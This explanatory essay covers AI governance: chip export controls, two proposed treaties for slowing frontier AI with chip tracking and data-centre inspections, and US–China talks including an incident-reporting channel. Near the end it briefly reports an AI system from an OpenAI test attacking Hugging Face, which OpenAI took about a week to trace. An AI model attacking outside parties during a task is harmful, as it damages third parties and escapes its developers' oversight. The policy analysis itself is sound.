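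If an agreement stopped the frontier from advancing but exempted open-weight models, those models would soon catch up, because they trail the frontier by months. Governments would then have to extend the restrictions to open-weight models or accept that everyone had frontier capabilities.

### What chip controls can do

The dispute over export controls is partly about their purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American controls on chips a "modest" intervention, since countries often restrict exports to keep a technological lead. They think the controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because anyone can download an open-weight model or pay to use a closed one over the internet.

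They are right about misuse, but less clearly right that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies dominate their supply chain. Once somebody has trained and published a model, however, a criminal can run a copy on far fewer chips without repeating the training, whereas every new bomb needs its own uranium. Chip controls can therefore slow a country trying to reach the frontier, but they hardly affect an attacker content with a published model.

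The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The best chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

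Export controls, which are national measures, could make a treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues' plan for tracking new chips relies on a concentrated supply chain. If the controls push China to build its own complete supply chain, inspectors will have more factories to watch and less help from Western companies.

### Two plans for slowing AI down

The AI Futures Project published its proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", in the summer of 2026. It and the draft by Scher and colleagues both start with the United States and China, but they differ in how much AI development they would allow:

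| | "AI 2040: Plan A" | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Slower and more open development, with superintelligence in 2040 | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades |
| Main limit | No runaway self-improvement; a pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts | No training above 10^24 calculations; approval and monitoring from 10^22; a ban on some research |
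| Who regulates | Each country regulates its own companies, and the others verify | A coalition governed by a council, initially of the United States and China |
| Verification | Devices in data centres; publication of research | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews with researchers, intelligence work |
| If the agreement breaks down | Destruction of data centres built since the agreement | Diplomacy and sanctions, then possibly stronger action against violators |

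Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the threshold in the three American state laws, and filing documents would not allow a company to exceed it. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also want to act before anyone trains one, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people used it as well as who trained new ones.

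Both plans depend on verification, which nobody has tested at this scale. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, about 99% of the computing relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion. A secret project could use smuggled chips, but Plan A argues that it could not keep pace with the open projects.

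This argument works better for a slowdown than for a halt. A small secret project falls further behind if the open projects keep improving, but it could eventually overtake them if they have all stopped. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find existing chips as well as track new ones. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to data centres at first, because nobody can yet reliably check remotely how a chip is being used.

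Both groups acknowledge that their plans have risks and drawbacks. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than the treaty would. Their ban on research would rank high on Narayanan and Kapoor's scale of extraordinary interventions, since it would be precautionary and would restrict people who had harmed nobody.

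Scher and colleagues also argue that resilience would not be enough. They support better defences but expect superintelligence to produce at least one weapon too hard to defend against, possibly a biological one. If they are right, every country would need protection from every developer, and local defences would not provide it. But they give no evidence of how likely such a weapon is, beyond the general difficulty of defending against biological attacks.

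The political prospects are poor. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and Axios reports that Plan A's team recognised a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China as obstacles. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Both groups would start with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues suggest measures to build confidence and transparency. Kokotajlo's suggestions include a national limit on the share of computing that companies devote to research, for instance 20%, with the rest reserved for customers.

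Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a less detailed plan in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Companies can admit evaluators without a treaty, but their commitments don't bind rivals that haven't made them.

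### What the United States and China have agreed

Official diplomacy has produced much less than either plan would require. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The American statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI". President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American wording does not mean that the talks are about the superhuman systems Scher and colleagues fear.

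Before the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The incident channel is the closest parallel to the convention that followed Chernobyl, and people on both sides of the dispute have reason to want it. Hugging Face could not tell at first whose AI had attacked it. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken an American company's test for an attack by the American government. A call from Washington could have prevented that mistake, but only if Washington knew about the test, and OpenAI took about a week to find out what had happened. International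 warnings therefore depend on national laws that make companies detect and report such accidents quickly.

After the meeting on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Trump also said that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI. When asked, he admitted that they had not defined these safeguards, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

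The American and Chinese governments are still competing. Bessent said keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the US tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. This supports the premise that neither country will hold back unless the other does, at least for now.

Talks can still be useful even if neither country slows down. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can benefit from AI only if a global security architecture keeps competing powers reasonably stable. Such an arrangement would not have to limit what companies build. The two governments could begin by turning the incident channel into a binding duty to report. A government could not easily hide a serious failure to report, since the victims would often discover the attack themselves. Limits on training would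 be much harder to agree on, because each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.
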